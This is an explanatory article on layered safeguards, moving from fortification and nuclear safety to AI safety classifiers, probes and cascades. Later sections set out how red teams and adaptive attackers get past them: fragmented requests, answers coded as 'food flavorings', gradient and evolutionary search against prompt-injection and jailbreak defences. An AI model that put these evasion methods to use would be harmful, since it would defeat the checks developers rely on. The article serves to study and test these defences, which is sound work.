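# Testing layered safeguards against attackers more capable than their designers assumed

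## What layered safeguards are, and what an assumed attacker is

Defence in depth is the practice of putting several safeguards between a source of danger and the harm it could do, so that one can fail without disaster. Each safeguard is called a layer, and the practice is also called layered safeguards. A castle with a moat, an outer wall and a keep has three layers. Nuclear power stations and hospitals use the same idea, and AI developers have recently adopted it to stop people from using their most capable models to cause serious harm. When the danger is a human attacker, the designers have to assume how much the attacker knows, how much they can spend and how long they will keep trying. A real attacker may exceed these assumptions, and it is difficult to learn beforehand how well the layers would then work.

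### Origins in fortification and nuclear safety

The idea began in warfare. Guarnieri, in *Defense in depth*, gives the example of Hierakonpolis in Egypt, where around 2900 BC the defenders relied on two parallel, independent walls and on troops who fought from behind them. An attacker had to get past one obstacle after another, and reached the city weakened and late. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe the military strategy as a way to slow an opponent's advance with many lines of defence instead of a single strong one.

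American nuclear officials took up the vocabulary in the 1950s. The earliest example Drouin and colleagues found is a March 1956 letter in which the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission described a reactor's location and containment building as a second line of defence behind careful design. According to a 1957 commission study, even if an accident destroyed the reactor core, the public would be in no danger unless two more lines of defence, the reactor vessel and the building around it, also failed.

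The scheme later grew to five levels, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out in full in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). First, sound design and construction keep the plant in normal operation. Second, if the plant strays from normal operation, control systems detect and correct the fault. Third, if that fails, engineered safety systems deal with the accident. Fourth, if those systems fail, the staff manage the severe accident. The fifth level is the emergency response outside the site. The levels protect four physical barriers around the radioactive material: the fuel, its metal cladding, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment.

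Designers size the safety systems for accidents they postulate in advance, such as a break in a coolant pipe. The IAEA concedes there is no guarantee that worse conditions will not occur, and the last two levels exist for that case. It also calls the independence of the levels "a key element", because a fire, a flood or an earthquake can damage several of them at once. Drouin and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a ship's engines. Four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to leave the ship adrift than one very good engine, and engines of different types are safer still, because a fault in one type need not affect another. They also reviewed some sixty years of documents and found almost no guidance on how to judge whether a plant has enough defence in depth.

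### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered safeguards comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) depicts the parts of an organisation, from senior decision makers to technical defences, as planes standing one behind another. An accident needs a "trajectory of opportunity" through gaps in the defences. Some gaps are active failures, the slips and rule-breaking of people at the controls. Others are latent failures, which a designer or manager introduced long before and which have no effect until a local event triggers them.

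The Swiss cheese image came later. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the drawing to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, and the familiar version appeared in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. That paper, *Human error* (Reason, 2000), compares each layer to a slice whose holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but harm follows when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

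Reason made this model for accidents. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that the holes open and close at random, and that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Perneger also asked 85 people who knew the model well, most of whom worked in health-care quality, how to use it to make a system safer. Of these, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although on Perneger's reading both answers fit. So even among specialists, the model is a weaker argument for more layers than its fame might suggest.

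Chance matters much less when the threat is a person looking for holes. They can probe the first layer until they get through and then start on the next, or look for a single trick that exploits the same weakness in every layer, without waiting for holes to line up by chance. They also learn from failed attempts. Engineers can estimate from industrial experience how often pipes break, but no such record exists for an opponent who will do whatever the designers did not plan for. Twenty years without an incident may only mean that nobody capable has tried. An attacker who studies a particular defence and changes the attack to suit it is called an adaptive attacker.

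Nuclear security, as distinct from nuclear safety, has had to deal with this difference. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection, which Drouin and colleagues quote, describe layers that an adversary has to overcome or circumvent, and accidents rarely circumvent a layer. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the barriers around a guarded site are not independent layers in the reactor engineer's sense, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder until a response arrives.

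### An AI model behind four layers

In a hypothetical case, a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a user's request, contains enough information about chemistry and biology to help someone make a weapon. Its developer wants chemists and biologists to keep using it, and adds four layers of safeguards to block everyone else.

The first safeguard is an input classifier. A classifier is a model that labels text, here as harmful or harmless, and can block it. The input classifier checks each request before it reaches the main model. The second safeguard is trained refusal, the main model's tendency to decline harmful requests because the developer trained it to. The third is an output classifier, which checks the answer before the user receives it. The last is account monitoring, in which the developer reviews each account's requests over days or weeks for patterns that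 no single request would show, and can suspend the account.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) precisely define the part with the two classifiers. Each classifier assigns a score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets a threshold for each. The user receives the model's answer only if the request and the answer both score below their thresholds; otherwise the user gets something else, such as an empty reply. They report that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using pipelines of this general type to guard Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 in 2025. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and a universal jailbreak is one attack pattern that works across many different harmful requests.

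A developer cannot make each layer as strict as possible, because a lower threshold stops more attacks but also produces more false refusals, which are harmless requests that the safeguards block or the model declines. To compare pipelines fairly, McKenzie and colleagues adjusted all of theirs to reject 15% of a set of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. They also kept every classifier smaller than the model it guarded, as they expect most companies to do, because a large classifier adds delay and cost to every request.

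### Series, cascades and the product rule

The input classifier, the trained refusal and the output classifier work in series, so an attack must get past all three. Account monitoring fits this description less well because it examines many requests together, often after the fact, so it may stop the next attempt but not the current one.

For layers in series there is a simple rule. Suppose that the input classifier misses 5% of attacks and that the output classifier also misses 5%. If their errors are independent, the share of attacks that both miss is

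0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25%, one attack in 400. A third layer of the same quality would bring it down to one in 8,000. This is the product rule, and much of the appeal of layered safeguards comes from it, since three mediocre layers multiply into something that looks excellent. The IAEA points to a further attraction. Where a plant has several independent levels, each one needs only moderate reliability, and moderate failure rates occur often enough for engineers to measure them. A single safeguard that had to do the whole job would fail so seldom that past experience could hardly confirm its reliability.

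This estimate of the joint miss rate is valid only if the layers fail independently. The second layer must miss only 5% of the attacks *that the first layer missed*, which is harder than missing only 5% of attacks in general. If the same attacks defeat both layers, the joint miss rate can be as high as 5%, in which case the second layer adds no protection. The 5% is also an average over the attacks the testers used, and an adaptive attacker has no reason to stick to those.

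In a cascade, a first layer that uses little compute screens everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate second layer, which makes the final decision. This can save a lot of compute, because most requests to a popular AI model are harmless and the second layer never has to process them. Suppose that each layer misses 5% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless texts, and that all these errors are independent. A text that the first layer clears never reaches the second, so an attack succeeds if the first layer misses it (5%), or if the first layer flags it and the second wrongly clears it (95% × 5%, or 4.75%). These assumptions give the following results.

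| Arrangement | Attacks that get through | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 5% | 5% |
| Two layers in series | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two layers in a cascade | 9.75% | 0.25% |

Layers in series catch more attacks than a cascade, but they also wrongly flag more honest users. A cascade misses at least as many attacks as its first layer would alone. Designers can compensate by setting that layer to flag more inputs, since the second layer will clear most of the false alarms. An attacker may still get past a cascade by fooling only the first layer, which is the least expensive to run.

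### The assumed attacker

These percentages mean little without a description of the attacker. The assumed attacker is the one the designers planned for, defined by skill, knowledge, budget, time and the number of attempts these allow. A stronger attacker exceeds the assumed one in at least one of these respects. Nuclear regulators write their assumption down as a "design basis threat". In other fields, designers often leave it unstated, and readers have to infer it from the tests the designers chose to run.

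In the example of the AI model with four layers, an attacker could exceed the designers' assumptions about knowledge, skill, budget or persistence. The designers may have assumed that attackers see only the model's replies, when the real attacker has a copy of the input classifier and can practise on it in private. They may have expected amateurs who copy jailbreaks from internet forums, but face a machine-learning specialist who writes software to search for new ones. The attacker may be able to pay for hundreds of accounts and rented computers instead of the one monthly subscription the designers assumed, and may still be working after six months when they expected attackers to lose interest after a weekend.

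More attempts give an attacker a better chance of success, even when the miss rate per attempt stays the same. If each attempt independently has the 0.25% chance given by the product rule, someone who tries 20 times by hand has about a 5% chance of at least one success, and a program that tries 1,000 times has about a 92% chance. Account monitoring may help by cutting the series of attempts short. Attackers can also use strength in one of the five respects to make up for weakness in another. Those with money can hire skilled people and pay for more attempts, and those who know the defence well need fewer attempts.

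Security researchers use two standard terms for part of what an attacker is assumed to know. With black-box access, an attacker sees only a system's responses. With white-box access, the attacker also sees its internal workings, which for an AI model are mainly its weights, the numbers set by training. McKenzie and colleagues also consider how far an attacker can interact with each layer separately. They mainly study an intermediate case, in which the attacker has black-box access to the whole pipeline but can tell which layer blocked a request. They report that Claude Opus 4's programming interface gave users this level of access in 2025. Black-box attackers can therefore differ considerably in what they can learn from a refusal.

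Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows the full design of a system. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more bluntly: "the enemy knows the system". Designers rely on the key's secrecy because a key is short and its owner can replace it in minutes if it leaks, whereas a design is the same in every copy, many people know it, and replacing it can take years. Kerckhoffs's principle covers only the attacker's knowledge of the design and leaves open their skill, budget, time and number of attempts.

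The principle is hard to apply to safeguards around an AI model because they have no clear equivalent of a key. A developer can keep a classifier's weights secret, but the weights are the working design, and training a new classifier takes far longer than changing a password. If a developer's layers stop only black-box attackers, the developer is relying on a secret that would be slow to replace.

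People who accept these definitions can still disagree about how much layers help against a stronger attacker. Some think each layer makes even a stronger attacker spend more time, money and attempts, with more chances to give up or set off an alarm. Others think an attacker who studies the layers will find a way through all of them, however low the product of their miss rates was in testing. A third group thinks designers should rely on safeguards whose strength does not depend on the attacker's ingenuity, such as a cipher with a key too long to guess.

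## The case for layers: each one adds to the attacker's work

People who defend layered safeguards usually concede that every layer can fail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, and the business magazine Raconteur reports that every model proved vulnerable to jailbreaks. Supporters of layers conclude that developers should combine several imperfect safeguards to make an attack take more work, rather than wait for a perfect one. The International AI Safety Report takes a similar position and illustrates it with a Swiss cheese diagram, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. The IAEA reasons similarly about reactors, asking for only moderate reliability from each level of protection.

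### How extra work protects

Safeguards that some attackers can beat may still prevent most attacks. If a chatbot's safeguards take a specialist weeks to beat, most people who want dangerous help from it will never get it, whereas safeguards that fail in an evening leave that help open to anyone with an evening to spend. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems so that their owners learn the weaknesses. In *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025) stressed the strategic importance of keeping a gap between defensive and malicious uses of AI. Safeguards can help maintain that gap even if they eventually fail.

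Developers can widen the gap by checking who the user is. Anthropic set up three tiers of access with fewer safeguards for vetted security professionals in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. It reserves the least restricted tier for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids. To get the less guarded version, an attacker has to pass vetting by Anthropic and the US government, which takes different skills from writing jailbreaks.

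The extra work also gives the defender time to notice the attack. In its announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic says it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, investigate those users, and update the classifiers if someone has found a weakness. It also expects the remaining jailbreaks to "require far more effort to discover".

The weak point in this argument is that attackers can share their work. A jailbreak may take an expert months to find, but if anyone can then paste it into a chat window, the second person to use it does almost no work. Anthropic accounts for this when it rates jailbreaks of its Fable model by how hard they are to discover, how easily someone could turn them into a tool, and how many capabilities they unlock, as El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) explains. A layer that is hard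 to beat only the first time stops protecting once the method spreads, unless the developer finds and closes the gap first.

### Whom Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of layering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes them as "complementary defensive elements" in a Swiss cheese model, alongside the guarded model's own training. The paper assumes the attacker is a non-expert who wants help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person cannot check the answers, so they have to be reliable, and they have to cover nearly every step of a long process in enough detail for a beginner to follow. A universal jailbreak would provide all of this, so the classifiers' main purpose is to prevent one.

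Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why partial success may not help a beginner much. The best tester in their first trial got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten steps, the chance of detailed answers throughout is then

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. For twenty steps it is about 0.004%. They present the model as an illustration, since it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Someone with a universal jailbreak would get an answer at every step, and the calculation would no longer apply. It is also much less reassuring about a stronger attacker. A trained chemist who needs help with only two of the ten steps would have a 36% chance of getting both.

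### Separate input and output classifiers

Anthropic starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. The rules might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then uses these rules to write many harmless and harmful requests and answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

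The 2025 system had an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic trained the input classifier to block harmful requests and also attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer look harmless to the output classifier.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

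Sharma and colleagues then ran a sample of the testers' prompts against the model with different numbers of layers. Without any safeguards, the attack success rate was about 16%. Adding trained refusal brought it down to 14%, adding the input classifier to 2%, and adding the output classifier to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks that had got past the other layers. This is good evidence that it added protection on these prompts. However, the testers had written the prompts for the full system and had often reworded the questions to look innocent, which probably explains why even the unguarded model seldom gave a harmful answer.

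Anthropic then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, using smaller classifiers. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% with trained refusal alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

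In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company points out that an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have repaired them. Even so, the result fits the argument that layers add to the attacker's work better than it fits any hope that they will keep every attacker out.

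### Judging the request and the answer together

Further testing showed that the input and output classifiers could together miss an attack even when each gave a reasonable verdict on its half of the conversation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered pieces of a harmful request through an otherwise harmless text, so that the input classifier did not recognise it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier had no access to the request, so it could not determine what the words stood for.

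Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request first, and then checks the answer, in batches of tokens, together with the request. Checking them together makes it much easier to recognise a strange remark about flavourings as code. One layer with more information worked better here than two layers with less, so the number of layers is a poor guide to the strength of a system. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the pair, so the team turned to a cascade to reduce it.

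### A probe and a second classifier

The cascade in the final version begins with a probe, a very small classifier that works on the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b).

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled exchanges sets *w* and *b*. The team averages the totals over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.

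Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues work through, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe can therefore check every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made from its Claude Haiku 4.5 model, and combines the two raw scores (the totals before σ):

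final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A high final score blocks the exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a month-long trial on real traffic in which the system blocked no one. The probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges for the second check. The full system would have refused 0.05% of all queries, so the second check cleared roughly 99% of what the probe had flagged. Anthropic puts the extra compute at roughly 1%.

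Human red teams attacked each design, again with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Added compute (separate classifiers = 100) | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
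| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak. They found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but this is weak evidence of improvement because they would have found only three or four at the old design's rate. The three newer designs together provide stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the old rate. The trials also differed in their rewards and questions, but Anthropic made most of those changes to help the testers, which should have made the newer designs look worse.

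The probe clearly saved compute, but it may have done less to reduce refusals. Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of queries. However, when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older pair of classifiers for this comparison, the pair refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the improvement probably came from better training and thresholds.

### Later results

By late 2025, AISI thought safeguards were improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The improvement has been uneven across developers. The August comparison in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of attempts in at least one area of misuse. It found many universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.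 Anthropic had earlier withdrawn Fable 5 for a time after a disputed bypass led to a US export ban, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*. The leaderboard compares whole products, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from extra layers and how much from training models better to refuse.

More skilled testers still get through. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Six hours of expert work would discourage a casual user, but it is a small expense for a criminal group that can hire people with the same skills.

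### Evasion can make the help worse

Layers may also protect by making the answers that get past them less accurate. To evade a classifier, an attacker may have to hide the request in code or make the model disguise its reply, which leaves the model less capacity for the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 49% and 32.3% under two evasive attacks. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options.

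Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. The quality of bomb instructions is hard to grade, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the mathematics refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. This loss hurts non-experts most, because experts are more likely to spot the mistakes.

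But the tax shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of biology questions. On average, the small Haiku 4.5 model lost 33.1% of its normal performance when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost only 7.7%. This is partly because stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't, so disguising a question with a cipher does little to degrade their answers.

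These averages include many jailbreaks that the deployed classifiers block. Among those that often got through, some complicated ciphers still reduced the model's performance by about a third, but an automated attack that evaded the classifiers on 92–100% of test prompts reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, therefore advise developers not to count on the tax in a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to release. They leave open whether the tax persists in longer work. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task over many actions, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%.

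### The probe as a single point of failure

The usual objection to a cascade, that an attacker need only fool the first stage, applies here too. In Anthropic's month-long trial, about 94.5% of traffic never reached the second classifier.

Anthropic replies that a probe is harder to fool than a classifier that works only on text. An attacker can disguise the words, but the model still has to work out what they mean in order to help, and the probe reads the activations where it does so. This is plausible, and some evidence supports it. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the larger separate classifier. But those attacks were a fixed collection, so the result is weak evidence of how the probe would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

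Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers, and that combining them stops more attacks than either alone. This answers only part of the objection, because the system combines their scores only after the probe has raised an alarm. The low threshold for passing exchanges on matters more, as does the model's own trained refusal, which an attacker must overcome even if the probe misses the request. The 1,700 hours of red-teaming are also evidence for the design, since the testers were free to beat it by fooling only the probe. The paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade, which had a small separate classifier in front, but outside experts did, with "substantial effort and automated tools".

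Faults in the surrounding software can defeat any of these designs. When Anthropic's paid testers attacked the first prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A layer may also be switched off. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months in its models' conversations with contractors, a total of about 133 million exchanges.

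## The case against relying on layers: an attacker who studies them gets through

Critics of layered safeguards object mainly to the confidence that developers draw from tests against attackers who have not studied the layers, and rarely to having several layers. Most of their evidence comes from adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs designed to make a model fail. Since 2017, researchers in this field have repeatedly attacked defences that did well in their designers' own tests, using knowledge of how the defences worked, and have beaten nearly all of them. They call this an adaptive evaluation, because the tester designs the attack after seeing the finished defence.

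### Ten detectors for altered images

The early work dealt with programs that label images. Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the program mislabels it. By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make programs label such images correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten of these detectors. They measured how much an attacker had to change an image, which they called its distortion:

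distortion = √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel *i* in the original image and x′ᵢ its value in the altered one. A useful detector should force the attacker to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew how it had been trained, and one who had a complete copy of it. Six detectors did significantly worse than their designers believed even against the attacker who did not know about them. The attacker with a copy evaded all ten. Five detectors required no extra distortion of the images to evade, three required a little, and two helped only on simple images. One of the detectors caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. Once the attacker had a copy, every attack succeeded, and the average distortion rose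 only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Carlini and Wagner's work also shows that a poor adaptive test can mislead. One detector ran each image through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and flagged images whose labels kept changing. Their first tailored attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Had they stopped there, the defence would have looked fairly strong. Their second attack succeeded 98% of the time. On small colour photographs it needed about five times the usual distortion, which was still too little to see. They considered this detector the only one of the ten "not completely broken".

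Another of the ten defences was itself layered. It used several simple classifiers in series and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Its designers had reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner tried a stronger attack on handwritten digits, that classifier caught 62% of attacks and wrongly flagged 37% of unaltered images. Each later classifier added more false alarms, and the full series rejected 92% of unaltered images.

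### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences make a strong one. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three combinations.

The first defense simplified each image in two ways and checked whether the label changed. One method removes small changes to many pixels and the other removes large changes to a few, so the designers expected each to cover the other's weakness. They had reported 99.74% accuracy in detecting attacks. He and colleagues got past the combination on every image they tried. For handwritten digits, this took 23% more distortion than beating the stronger method alone. For photographs it took less, probably because their search against the stronger method alone had not found the smallest change that would beat it.

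The second combination had one general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on a group of digits. Its designers assumed that no attacker could fool all the classifiers at once. He and colleagues made them all agree on a wrong label for every image, using 81% more distortion than fooling a single classifier required. The third combined three detectors from separate research groups and raised the distortion needed from 0.11 to 0.18, or about 60%. These layers forced the attacker to distort the images more, but the altered images still looked normal.

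To find out why the detectors added so little, He and colleagues designed attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two. Attacks on either of the first two fooled the other about half the time (43% and 51%), so adding a second detector stopped about half the attacks designed for the first alone. Both sets fooled the third detector more than 90% of the time, but this may be weak evidence of shared weaknesses, since Carlini and Wagner had already found that the third detector did not work on these photographs. An attacker who designs for all the detectors together does not need attacks on one to carry over to the others, because the search considers only images that fool every detector. The product rule cannot describe such an attacker, even if the detectors make independent errors on ordinary attacks.

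*ATHENA* (2020) argues instead that weak defences can complement each other if they are numerous and diverse, though it accepts that two or three ways of transforming an image are unlikely to stop every kind of attack. Having many defences does not seem to be enough on its own, since the specialist defence that He and colleagues beat had 21 classifiers. Diversity might help more, but finding out how much requires measuring how often the layers fail together.

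### Defences that hid the way through

Designers responded to these results by testing against attackers with white-box access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences, presented at a leading 2018 conference, whose designers claimed they could withstand such attackers. Most attack programs use the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Seven of the nine defences disrupted this calculation, sometimes by accident, so the standard programs failed even though altered images that would fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues used other search methods to beat six of the seven completely and one partly.

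They could not disprove the claims made for the other two defences. Both used adversarial training, in which the designers generate attacks while training the model and teach it to label them correctly. The better of the two still labelled 47% of small photographs correctly under attack, while most of the defeated defences labelled less than 10% correctly. Adversarial training therefore gives real protection, but only against the kind of small change the designers trained for.

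Two groups had also added a second defence to adversarial training. One reported 80% accuracy under attack, but the re-test found only 30%. This was worse than adversarial training alone, because the designers had trained the combined system against a weaker attack. The other group's second defence made no difference. An extra layer can make a system weaker if it leads the designers to train or test the rest less thoroughly.

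Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others repeated the exercise on newer defences in 2020. They tested each defence against the kind of attacker its designers had claimed it could stop, and most of the defended models were no more accurate than undefended ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites this work among several studies in which variants of simple, known attacks broke defences published at leading conferences.

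### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Testing became harder when the field turned to language models. The goal of an attack on an image classifier is clear, to cause a wrong label with a small change, but people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer from a language model. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers now study problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Nasr and colleagues think testing has also become less rigorous. Many designers try their defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or briefly run a general attack program without adapting it.

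In a paper released in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The paper is part of the USENIX Security 2026 conference. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page so that an AI agent working for another person will read and obey them. Three of the defences add instructions or markings to the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are classifiers that screen text for attacks, and two run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

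The team used four families of search:

- Gradient-based programs use white-box access to calculate which words to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- Human attackers use their own ingenuity. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

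The team chose the methods it thought most likely to work against each defence, so no defence faced all four. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request in the test.

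The table shows the seven defences that the team added to existing models in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The fixed attack uses a standard template, while the adaptive attack uses evolutionary search with up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Defence | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
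|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Secret check | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

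The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a test using it on that model would have given even a useless defence a perfect score. The adaptive results are less uniform than the headline figure, since Spotlighting and PIGuard kept the attack's success rate below 50% on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome this resistance, but they did not test it, and their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

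These results also weaken the argument that layers protect by adding work for the attacker. In the scenarios where the search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success was 13 without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. A program can easily make 46 attempts. Keeping the design secret also added little work. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without knowing how it worked, and in 95% once the team supplied the details.

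People did better than the search program. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most individual submissions failed, however, which gives some support to the case for layers. In one challenge with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. But in another challenge, with a different model, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organisers added PromptGuard. Participants varied so much in skill that we can learn little about the best attackers from these averages.

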